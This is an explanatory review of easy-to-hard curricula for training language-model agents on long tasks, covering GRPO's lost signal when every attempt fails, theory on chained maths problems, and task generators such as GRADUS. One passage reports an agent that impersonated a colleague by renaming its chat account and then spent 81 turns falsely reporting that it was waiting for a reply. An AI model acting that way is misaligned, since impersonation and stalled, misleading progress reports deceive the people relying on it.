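# Easy-to-hard curricula for training language-model agents on long tasks, and how to test what each stage teaches

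## Long tasks, sparse rewards and training in stages

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Such agents book travel, repair software and search the web. Developers often train them for long tasks in stages, starting with easier or shorter tasks, an ordering called a curriculum. The idea is decades older than language models, but it is especially appealing for long tasks because the usual training method gets little or no signal from a task on which the agent always fails.

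### One task, turn by turn

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on tasks that span several online services. In its example, the agent plans a trip by booking a flight and a hotel, then reserving a restaurant table that suits the flight's arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's tastes. Suppose the agent searches for flights and books one that lands at 18:40. It then searches for hotels, reserves a room, looks for restaurants near the hotel and books a table for 20:00.

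A turn is one action and its result. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its actions, observations and final reward. At each turn, the model has access only to the instruction and the history so far, and not to the services' databases or the grading rules.

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, which is six here. The steps are dependent because an early error can affect later ones, as when a misread arrival time spoils the dinner reservation several steps later. Three unrelated bookings would be three short tasks, because an error in one would not affect the others.

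Developers also give each attempt an interaction budget, which limits the agent's turns or time. Yu and colleagues set it at 32 turns for their two-service tasks and 40 for harder ones, although their reference solutions average about 5 to 14 steps. Programming tasks take many more turns. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns per attempt, under a limit of 150.

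*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes long tasks from long context and long-term memory. Context length is a property of the model, the amount of text it can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session remains available later. Neither implies a long task. Software around the model can summarise old turns so that a long task fits in a short context, and a chatbot can store a user's food preferences without ever facing a long task. The survey also distinguishes long tasks from the "time horizon" used to measure capability, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate.

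The number of steps an agent takes can differ widely from the number a task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Sorting tasks by the length of such runs would partly sort them by the agent's mistakes. The length of a reference solution is a better guide to the steps required, but it is not exact because, as Yu and colleagues point out, other valid solutions may be shorter.

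### Learning from examples and learning from outcomes

Developers commonly train agents in two ways, often one after the other. In one, supervised fine-tuning, they collect example trajectories in which the task goes well and adjust the model's weights to make the same actions more likely. Training minimises the sum over turns of −log π(a_t | I, h_t), where π is the model's probability of the example's action a_t, given the instruction I and the history h_t. Only the agent's own outputs count towards this loss, so the model does not learn to predict what the airline's system returns.

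The examples usually come from a stronger model, and they are expensive to produce for long tasks. They also cover only situations that the stronger model's own actions led to, so a weaker model acting alone will soon reach situations that the examples never covered.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task, a program checks the result, and training makes the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest reward is sparse, which means the agent gets 1 at the end if the attempt succeeded, 0 if it failed, and nothing along the way. A sparse reward is hard to misinterpret because it measures exactly what the developer wants, but it carries very little information. If the agent books the right flight and the right hotel but then reserves a table for 18:00, before the plane has landed, it scores the same 0 as an agent that never searched for a flight.

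The reinforcement learning method that matters most here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, describe it as the choice of most recent work on training agents. The agent attempts the same task G times, and each attempt i receives a reward R_i. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its siblings:

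A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every token the agent generated in attempt i gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. In the attempt that failed on the restaurant, training therefore makes the correct flight booking less likely, along with the bad reservation. Such errors can average out over many groups because correct bookings appear more often in successful attempts, but this requires some attempts to succeed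 in the first place.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each numerator is then 0 − 0, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) extends the proof to variants that compare individual steps instead of whole attempts. Those advantages are also zero when no attempt earns any reward. Some implementations still apply a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, but that penalty contains no information about how to do the task. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also have zero advantage, but this matters less because the agent can already do those tasks.

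If the agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts per group, Hu and colleagues calculate that 66% of groups are wasted at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. They put the success rate of untrained open models on their long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower. The waste is worst at the start of training, when the agent is weakest and a signal would help most. Longer tasks tend to have lower p because there are more steps to get wrong.

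In one of their groups, all eight attempts to rebuild a retail database scored zero. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one built the complete database but never submitted it. Training with the sparse reward would have treated all eight alike.

Failed groups also weaken the update from groups whose rewards vary, because the loss is averaged over the whole batch. Attempts with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor, so the gradient shrinks in proportion. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports a run in which about 40% of the batch had zero advantage. *T1* (2026) describes a trial of GRPO on long command-line tasks in which the training reward fluctuated without a trend and the agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20. Two checkpoints so early in training are weak evidence of a plateau, and *T1* attributes the result partly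 to a separate problem, which is that spending many attempts on each task leaves room for fewer distinct tasks in a batch.

*DAPO* (2025) gets around the problem by dropping groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This is reasonable when such groups are rare, but on hard, long tasks it discards most attempts. Hu and colleagues instead give partial credit for progress, which requires a reliable way to score unfinished work.

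Another option is to show the agent successful examples first. Hou and colleagues trained a weak 8-billion-parameter model on software repair and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score from 11.2% to 15.9%, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 24.4%. For a stronger model that began at 53.2%, the same two recipes reached 58.4% and 59.9%, a much smaller gap. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model that already succeeds half the time has fewer failed groups for fine-tuning to fix. However, the combined recipe also used more compute and took its examples from a far larger model, so the comparison does not cleanly test that explanation.

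A curriculum changes the tasks but not the reward or the algorithm. If the agent trains on tasks it solves about half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will be all failures or all successes. Practice on those tasks is meant to raise p on harder ones from near zero to a value that gives GRPO a useful training signal.

### The parts of a curriculum

A level is a set of tasks of similar difficulty, which the curriculum's designer may define by the number of steps, the number of services involved or something else. A stage is a period of training on one level or a mixture of levels, starting from the previous stage's final weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, here usually from the end of a stage. Yu and colleagues, for instance, begin with supervised fine-tuning on tasks that involve a single service, then run four stages of reinforcement learning on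 increasingly complicated tasks. At each transition they load the weights from the previous stage and reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that tracks recent updates.

The promotion rule determines when training moves to the next stage. In work before language-model agents, designers typically trained on each task until performance stopped improving, and sometimes for a fixed number of attempts, according to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020). A rule that promotes too early brings back the failed groups, and one that promotes too late uses compute on tasks the agent has already mastered. Curricula are usually compared with mixed training, which draws tasks from all levels in random order.

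### Curricula before language-model agents

Animal trainers have long used a similar method called shaping. In machine learning, *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a small neural network's success in learning a simple grammar seemed to depend on starting with restricted capacity. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut seriously questioned that conclusion in 1999.

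Bengio and colleagues gave curricula their name in machine learning and formally defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that grows steadily more diverse, never reduces the weight on any example, and ends at the full target distribution. In one experiment they taught a network to classify shapes, first squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. Test error was lowest when the network spent the first half of the training time on the easy shapes. To check whether the gain came merely from seeing more examples, they also trained a network on both sets together, and it did significantly worse. In a second experiment, on predicting the next word of a text, the gain was statistically significant but small. The average log rank of the correct word was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without, where lower is better. They described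 the pace of both curricula as arbitrary.

Many staged curricula for agents would not meet that definition. When a stage trains only on its own level, as in Yu and colleagues' work, the weight on earlier levels drops to zero, and nothing in the training data keeps the agent from forgetting what it learned there. These curricula do meet the looser definition of Narvekar and colleagues, in which a curriculum can be as simple as an ordered list of tasks.

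Robotics researchers worked on sparse rewards well before anyone trained language-model agents on long tasks. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to fit a ring over a peg, with a reward only for finishing. An arm that starts far from the peg almost never finishes by chance, so they started it next to the goal and gradually moved the starting position further back. They favoured positions from which the arm succeeded sometimes but not always. In the later method GRPO, a group of attempts has mixed results under the same conditions.

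In 2020 Narvekar and colleagues surveyed this work, most of which used curricula designed by hand. They recommended judging a curriculum by comparing the agent's performance on the final task with that of an agent trained on that task from the start. They also warned that the result can depend on whether the comparison includes time spent on the easier tasks. An agent that appears to learn the final task faster may have used more training in total.

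Two questions about staged training of language-model agents remain. The first is whether training on tasks from easy to hard works better than training on the same tasks, with the same amount of compute, without that order. The second is how to tell whether a later stage taught a harder skill. Even when the comparison is fair, a good final-task score is not enough to answer the second question. An agent that plans more trips correctly after its last stage may have learned to use one service's arrival time when planning the next, or it may make fewer mistakes on bookings it could already handle.

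## The theoretical case for training on short tasks first

Groups in which every attempt fails become more common as tasks get longer. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) works out how quickly the training signal fades and how much of it a curriculum can restore. The models in that paper are not agents, because they write one long solution to a mathematics problem without acting in an environment. The argument still broadly applies to agents, since it requires only a series of dependent steps and a reward at the end.

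### Chains of school mathematics problems

Motwani and colleagues start from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and link the problems so that each answer supplies a number in the next. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times what Weng earned. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week, and each letter has one page for every dollar Betty still needs. The final question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answers are $10, $5 and 1,040 pages, and the reward depends only on the last.

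A program can build such chains at any length and compute the answers, so the designer can control the horizon without needing new problems. The model trains on single problems, then on chains of two, then three, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights.

If errors were independent, a model that solves single problems with probability p would solve a chain of h problems with probability p^h. The untrained model solved 83% of single problems, which predicts 69% on chains of two, but it solved only 35% of those. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

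s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

Here s_j is the probability that the first j steps are all correct, p is reliability on a single problem, and σ_j is reliability on the extra work needed at depth j, such as remembering an earlier answer and putting it in the right place. Depth 1 needs no extra work, so σ_1 = 1. The two measured figures imply that σ_2 was about 0.51. Because σ_j includes every effect that p leaves out, it would also be lower if awkward numbers made the later problems harder.

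In this model, training on single problems can raise p but not σ_j. If σ_j were 0.9 at each of the nine later steps of a ten-step task, an agent with p = 1 would still succeed only 39% of the time. Some training on longer chains is therefore necessary, and the remaining question is when to start it.

### The signal in a batch of attempts

Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, from a batch of N attempts. The estimate is noisy because the attempts are random. Motwani and colleagues measure its quality by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. They prove that an update with a well-chosen step size achieves at least a fraction 1/(1 + 1/SNR) of the improvement that a noise-free gradient would guarantee. This fraction is one half when the SNR is 1 and about 9% when it is 0.1.

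When success is rare, the ratio follows from a short calculation, given here in simplified form:

1. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. If the success rate s is close to zero, this weight is nearly 1 for a success and nearly 0 for a failure, so almost all the signal comes from successes.
2. Let v be what one success contributes to the gradient. The average contribution per attempt is then s·v, and its variance is about s·‖v‖².
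3. Averaging over N attempts keeps the mean and divides the variance by N. The ratio is therefore about s²‖v‖² ÷ (s‖v‖²/N), which equals N·s.

In other words, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly the number of successes in the batch. Keeping it at 1 takes about 1/s attempts.

Suppose the model gets each step right 70% of the time, given that all earlier steps were right. It then completes a ten-step task in 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of attempts, and all eight attempts in a group fail about 80% of the time. On a two-step task it succeeds 49% of the time, and all eight attempts fail less than 1% of the time. Because the success rate shrinks by a constant factor with each added step, the batch size needed to train on full-length tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps.

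A larger batch reduces noise, but even a noise-free update would achieve little. The gradient for any one of the ten steps is multiplied by the probability of getting the other nine right, which is about 4%. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the square of the gradient, so it is about 600 times smaller than if the other nine steps were certain to be right.

### What the curriculum changes

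In stage k of the curriculum, the model trains on chains of k steps, having already learned the first k − 1. Most attempts reach the new step, so the final reward mostly depends on whether the model gets that step right. In the theory, the model advances to the next stage once its reliability on the new step reaches 1 − ε.

To succeed on the full task with probability c, the model needs (1 − ε)^H ≥ c, where H is the full horizon, so ε can be at most about (−ln c)/H. For 50% success over ten steps, this approximation gives 6.9%. The exact value is 6.7%, so each step must be about 93.3% reliable before promotion.

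The signal is weakest just before promotion, when nearly every attempt succeeds. The failures are the informative attempts, and they occur at a rate of about ε. The ratio at that point is proportional to N·ε, so the batch must grow as 1/ε, which is linear in H.

| Steps in the full task | Success rate at 70% per step | Attempts per success, training at full length | ε for 50% success overall | 1/ε, training by curriculum |
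|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 35 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 20 | 0.08% | about 1,250 | 3.4% | 29 |
| 30 | 0.002% | about 44,000 | 2.3% | 44 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how batch size grows and are not recommended settings. The difference in batch size is small at ten steps and a thousandfold at thirty. The curriculum also has H stages with many updates in each, so its total compute grows faster than its batch size. The total remains polynomial in H as long as the gradient for the new step does not vanish too quickly as the model approaches promotion to the next stage.

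*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states the condition more generally: a curriculum is more efficient when its stages together need fewer samples than direct training on the target. That is close to a definition, but it shows why the spacing of levels matters. In a task with six choices in a row and ten options at each, finding the right sequence by chance takes about a million attempts. Finding one choice at a time takes about ten attempts per stage, or sixty in all. If one stage adds three choices at once, that stage alone takes about a thousand. The largest jump therefore accounts for most of the attempts, and adding levels elsewhere does little to reduce the total.

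Proofs that easy-to-hard training helps tend to assume that the stages are well spaced in difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives its bounds by assuming that difficulty rises, and the tolerated error falls, by a constant factor from each stage to the next. Someone building tasks for a travel-booking agent has no guarantee that such a series of stages exists.

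### How well the assumptions hold

The h1 proof gives each depth its own parameters, apart from a shared block for p, so practice on short chains cannot improve σ_j at greater depths. The measurements do not fit this well. Dividing accuracy on four-problem chains by accuracy on three-problem chains gives a rough estimate of reliability at the fourth step. This estimate rose from 33% to 41% after training on chains of up to three problems, while p rose by only two points. Some of the skill seems to transfer to depths the model has not practised, which supports using a curriculum but weakens the case for a separate stage at every depth.

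Motwani and colleagues also assume that the model keeps what it learned earlier, because every short chain is part of a longer one. This is reasonable for their chains, since a model can't solve five linked problems without solving the first two. It is less reasonable for agents whose training levels involve different kinds of tasks. A stage on hotel and restaurant bookings gives no practice at searching for flights unless the designer includes some.

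The theory assumes that a model moves to the next stage only after mastering the current one, and this is the assumption the experiment departed from most. Each stage ran for 200 training steps, and the next stage started from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. For a 50% success rate on chains of five, the theory would require about 87% reliability at each step. After the two-problem stage, the same kind of estimate puts the second step at about 65%. Moving on at that level does little harm over a few stages, because more than half of attempts still reach the next step. Over ten steps at 65% each, though, the success rate would be 1.3%, and the original problem would return. Because the experiment did not follow the theorem's promotion rule, its gains do not test the theorem.

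The model's chains also differ from real agent tasks in that one wrong step always ruins the attempt. An agent that books the wrong flight may read the confirmation, notice the mistake and cancel, so its success rate need not fall exponentially with the number of steps.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) distinguishes critical turns, where the choice of action changes the expected outcome, from routine turns, where the likely actions are interchangeable. For a programming agent, deciding which file to repair is critical, while deciding whether to rerun the tests or open a saved log is routine. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so routine turns add noise to the gradient without adding signal. If a fraction ρ of turns is critical, a method that scores each turn perfectly has a higher (unsquared) signal-to-noise ratio than GRPO, by a factor proportional to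 1/√ρ. With the number of critical turns fixed, reducing their share of an attempt from 20% to 5% would double that factor. A curriculum that only removes routine turns would reduce this noise, but it would not give the agent easier decisions to learn from.

### Per-step rewards and other remedies

The same proof shows that rewarding each correct step can also prevent the amount of training needed from growing exponentially with task length, without a curriculum. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 after each correct step, as long as every earlier step was also correct. An attempt that gets three steps right and fails at the fourth now receives 3 instead of 0. If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time, 34% of attempts reach the fourth step, and all of them provide information about it, whatever happens later.

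With per-step rewards, early steps improve first, and as they become reliable, more attempts reach the later ones. Motwani and colleagues call the first unlearned step the frontier, and show that the batch size required there is linear in H, as it is for a curriculum. Per-step rewards may be slightly faster, since the model can begin learning later steps before it fully masters earlier ones. The choice between the two methods depends largely on what the developer can supply. Per-step rewards need a reliable check on every intermediate step, whereas a curriculum needs only short tasks with checkable final answers.

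Partial credit can also reward the wrong behaviour. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give credit for reaching the intermediate results of a reference solution. A naive version can give more credit to an attempt that reaches many of these results but fails than to one that succeeds by a different route. They fix this by treating every intermediate result as reached once the attempt reaches the goal. The best policies are then the same as under the sparse reward, provided some policy can reach the goal almost surely. They also find the exponential loss of signal under sparse rewards, which they state as p^(n/2) for n intermediate results. This agrees with h1 once squared, because they too use the unsquared ratio. The method needs a reference solution for each task, but no easier tasks.

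Supervised fine-tuning is another remedy. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a small transformer that must apply a list of operations in order. They prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning starts with an almost flat gradient when the list exceeds a certain length, while fine-tuning on correct solutions succeeds on much longer lists because it gives feedback on each step.

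Learning from sparse rewards does not always require exponentially many samples. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that outcome feedback has no inherent statistical disadvantage when the data have good coverage, or roughly, when they include enough of the behaviour a good policy would show. For learning from a fixed dataset, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds a penalty of only one extra factor of the horizon. However, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs problems that are learnable from a polynomial number of samples with per-step rewards but not with outcome rewards. Coverage explains much of the difference between the first two results and h1. A model that completes 2.8% of its attempts rarely produces a correct example of the whole task, and a curriculum is one way to make such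 examples more common.

### Training on all lengths at once

The exponential advantage in h1 is over training only on full-length tasks. Few developers would do that if they had shorter tasks, so mixed training is the more useful comparison. The theoretical advantage over mixed training is much smaller.

Suppose each batch uses a length chosen at random from 1 to H. Batches shorter than the length the model needs to learn next cannot teach the new step, and nearly every attempt fails in much longer ones. About one batch in H has the right length, so Motwani and colleagues estimate that mixed training takes about H times as long as a curriculum. This slowdown is substantial, but it grows linearly with H rather than exponentially. In their own experiment, mixed training over five lengths left the model worse on two-problem chains than before training. The estimate doesn't explain this decline,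 because a fivefold slowdown would only make the improvement smaller.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) shows that short tasks can be essential even when training follows no schedule. Its model sees the links of two chains in arbitrary order and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The task is easy when the starting point is near the end. If a fixed share of the training tasks is easy, a one-layer transformer learns, in time polynomial in the chain length, to follow the links. If every task requires following at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. In a related experiment on systems of equations, a 3-billion-parameter language model reached 52.9% on the hardest level after training only on that level, and 96.2% after training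 on a uniform mixture of all levels.

Huang and colleagues explain how training on a mixture of short and long tasks can produce an easy-to-hard order without a schedule, which they call an implicit curriculum. In their model, the gradient from tasks of length L is proportional to Δ^L · (1 − Δ), where Δ is close to the probability of getting a single step right. Δ^L is small when tasks of that length nearly always fail, and 1 − Δ is small when there is little left to learn. With Δ at 0.7 for both lengths, two-step tasks contribute about 17 times as much gradient as ten-step tasks, but at 0.95 they contribute only 1.5 times as much. The gradient peaks at Δ = L/(L + 1), which is 0.67 for two steps and 0.91 for ten, so longer tasks become most useful later in training. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar result for supervised learning,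 where a mixture of easy and hard data has the same effect as explicit stages.

The implicit curriculum works best when the task lengths are close together. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, progress on one length starts to help with the next before the model has fully learned the first. With large gaps, the model masters the shorter tasks and then goes through a long plateau with almost no reward on the longer ones. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained language models to multiply numbers of various lengths. With large gaps, accuracy on the longest numbers in training stayed at zero throughout.

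Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem seems to conflict with this, because it covers mixtures of easy and hard tasks with nothing in between. The two analyses make different assumptions about what length changes. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' analysis, following a link works the same way at any distance from the end of a chain, so a model that learns it on short tasks can use it on long ones. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, a longer list of operations spreads attention more thinly, which makes each step less reliable. This plays a similar role to σ_j in h1, except that the same attention parameters serve every length. Which assumption fits a given agent has to be tested, and the answer affects how closely its designer needs to space the levels.

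Even a polynomial slowdown can determine whether training succeeds on a limited compute budget. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trains a small model on a task that requires looking up to 256 steps ahead. Gradually raising the maximum lookahead during training brought accuracy to 98%, while a run with the maximum fixed at 256 from the start stalled near 45% within the same compute budget.

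All of these models define difficulty mainly by length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also require rarer skills than easy ones, or appear in quite different contexts, and their theory does not cover those cases. For example, an agent could practise many single-service bookings without ever having to reconcile conflicting information from two services.

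## Curricula that order tasks by their structure

The number of steps is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket. If the fare is refundable, the agent looks up the booking and cancels it. If the rules forbid cancellation, the agent may have to work out that upgrading the ticket first would make it cancellable. This adds only one action, but the agent has to notice that one rule affects another.

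Curriculum designers mostly rely on four measures of difficulty: the number of parts in a task, the number of rules that interact, the difference in reward between good and bad actions, and how often a current model fails.

### How the measures differ

Counting the parts of a task requires no trial runs, and the count stays the same throughout training. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu et al., 2024) counts the requirements in an instruction. A request for the three best-selling products in January 2023 has two, the ranking and the date. The paper also sorts tasks by the number of steps they require, based on the shortest successful attempt by any of its models. This leaves out tasks that no model completed, which probably include the hardest ones.

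Counting interacting rules comes closer to measuring what makes the upgrade-and-cancel task hard, but it works best where someone has written the rules down. It also misses other sources of difficulty, such as a vague request or a search that returns fifty similar products. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) rates tool-use tasks on several scales, including the length of the tool-call chain, how hard the information is to find, and how hard a tool's inputs are to infer.

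The reward gap is the difference in reward between two ways of continuing from the same point in a task. If one usually leads to success and the other to failure, the better choice should be easy to learn. The gap measures how clearly the data separate good actions from bad ones, not how hard the good actions are to carry out.

A model's failure rate reflects every source of difficulty at once. Using it to measure difficulty also fits the theory, since the learning signal is strongest at intermediate success rates, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. However, the failure rate does not show why the model fails, so a task whose broken checker rejects every answer looks like the hardest task. The estimate is also noisy. If a model solves a task half the time, its measured success rate over eight attempts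 has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

Failure rates also change as the model learns. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) divides tasks into easy and hard by the average score of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model over eight attempts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, training on the easy tasks alone raised that model's score on the hard test tasks by 60.1 points. Those tasks were probably hard in large part because the model was unfamiliar with the shop, which training on the easy tasks could fix.

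In the same experiments, training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually gave the best results. In BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions, this order beat training on easy tasks alone by 2.0 points and training on hard tasks alone by 3.3. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of order, because each run on a single difficulty level lacks half of the tasks.

The measures can rank the same tasks in opposite orders. An agent that handles each simple cancellation correctly 98% of the time will complete a list of ten in about 82% of attempts. Suppose it discovers the upgrade in only 30% of attempts. A curriculum based on length would put the upgrade task first, while one based on failure rate would put the ten cancellations first. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this split among curricula for reasoning models: the E2H method ranks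 problems by success rate, and Re-Schedule ranks them by the structure of the reasoning they require.

Designers can also combine measures. At the Nanbeige lab, a solver model attempts each generated task several times. When it reliably solves a task, the generator makes that task harder on one or more of the structural scales.

### Building harder tasks from an environment's rules

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS, a system that generates training tasks for one fixed environment, such as an airline's booking service. It starts with the written policies, the code of the tools and the layout of the database. From these, a language model called the proposer writes what they call guarded operators. Each one describes an action a as a list of conditions and consequences:

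g(a) = {r_1 ⇒ q_1, r_2 ⇒ q_2, …}

If condition r_i holds, outcome q_i follows. For cancellation, the airline gives a refund if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Otherwise the agent must refuse. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so an agent that ignores them can still process the cancellation.

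The operators show how one action can change the conditions for another. GRADUS uses these links to extend a task one level at a time, as in Ping and colleagues' worked example:

0. A customer asks to cancel an old, uninsured economy booking because of a change of plans, and the agent must refuse.
1. The customer asks for a way around the rule. The agent must suggest an upgrade to business class and then cancel.
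2. The customer also wants to change the baggage on another booking.
3. The customer then asks for a replacement flight, which has too few seats.
4. The customer wants to cancel every booking except one. The rules allow some cancellations outright, allow one only after an upgrade, and forbid another because the customer has already flown part of the trip.

A program randomly chooses the type of extension: a causal link, a separate request, or the same action repeated over a set. The proposer writes the extended task, or declines if the result would make no sense. A running record of the rules and outcomes already covered is used to steer the proposer towards neglected ones. Finally, the proposer may make the request vaguer or more insistent without changing the correct actions.

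Depth counts the three types of extension equally, even when an extension does not lengthen the horizon. The baggage change at depth 2, for example, adds work, but nothing else depends on it. Depth still tracks difficulty well on average, though a particular depth-3 task may not be harder than a particular depth-2 task. The student model's success rate, measured before it trained on the tasks, fell steadily from 87% on the shallowest tasks to 17% on the deepest.

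Many task generators often discard difficult tasks, because they keep a task only if a strong model solves it straight away. GRADUS instead replays the proposed solution and the model's attempt from the same starting database. If the outcomes differ, a language model decides whether to repair the task or search for a better attempt. Medium-hard and hard tasks together made up 41% of the tasks GRADUS accepted in the first round, 75% of those it recovered in the second, and 83% of those it recovered in the third.

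Ping and colleagues used two proposers, Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3-235B, to write the training tasks. They tested the resulting agents on new tasks in the same environments. τ²-Bench covers customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and CAR-Bench covers an in-car voice assistant. The student in this table is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and each figure averages three parts of a benchmark.

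| Training of the student | Proposer | τ²-Bench | CAR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59% | 47% |
| Supervised | Qwen3-235B | 76% | 62% |
| Supervised | Opus 4.5 | 84% | 76% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% |

In the headline comparison, the model scores 89% on τ²-Bench and 83% on CAR-Bench with Opus as the proposer, and 76% and 62% with Qwen, but only the Opus figures include reinforcement learning. With supervised training alone, Opus's lead shrinks from 13 to 8 points on τ²-Bench and from 21 to 14 on CAR-Bench. Opus also supplied nearly twice as many supervised tasks for CAR-Bench, so the remaining difference does not reflect quality alone.

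There is good evidence that the way GRADUS generates tasks matters. With the same proposer, the same 8-billion-parameter student and the same data budget, its tasks led to an average score of 76%, against 59% for the best of three other generation methods. The effect of increasing depth is less clear. On the part of CAR-Bench that tests ambiguous requests, removing the guarded operators lowered the score from 60% to 45%, while removing the step-by-step extension of tasks lowered it only to 55%. The 60% and 55% scores each have a standard deviation of five points.

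None of these experiments tests whether the order of tasks matters. GRADUS uses most tasks at depths 1 to 3 for supervised fine-tuning and most at depths 4 and 5 for reinforcement learning, so the move to deeper tasks coincides with a change of training method. Ping and colleagues could separate the two effects by repeating both phases with tasks of all depths in each, but they do not report such a run.

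### Ordering pieces of a trajectory

A curriculum can also order short pieces of an agent's attempts. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this with Hierarchical Preference Learning. The method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike in GRPO, the agent does not interact with the environment during this training.

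Gao and colleagues first fine-tune a model on successful trajectories from GPT-4o. They then divide each of those trajectories into action groups, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. From the point where each group begins, the fine-tuned model generates an alternative group of the same length. To score a group G, the model finishes the task five times from where G ends, and the average final reward is r̂(G). The reward gap between the expert's group and the alternative is

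ΔR = r̂(G_expert) − r̂(G_alternative)

If four of five continuations succeed after the expert's group and one succeeds after the alternative, the gap is 0.6.

The curriculum sorts the pairs into a three-by-three grid by group length and reward gap. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the cutoffs are three and six actions for length, and 0.7 and 0.4 for the gap. Training starts with short pairs that have a large gap. It then adds short pairs with a medium gap and medium-length pairs with a large gap, and finally uses all nine cells.

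Five continuations give a poor estimate of the gap. If the true success rates are 80% and 20%, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.25, almost the width of the middle band, so many pairs will land in the wrong cell. A small gap also doesn't always mean that the choice is subtle. When the agent is looking for a mug, it may not matter which cupboard it opens first, so there is little to learn from the pair. Early in a long task, both scores may be low because the model usually fails later whatever it does now.

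Gao and colleagues tested the curriculum by removing one or both of its orderings. Each score is the average of six results from ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a database-query benchmark.

| Ordering | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Length and gap | 58.73 | 67.81 |
| Gap only | 58.25 | 66.94 |
| Length only | 57.52 | 66.74 |
| None | 57.58 | 65.30 |

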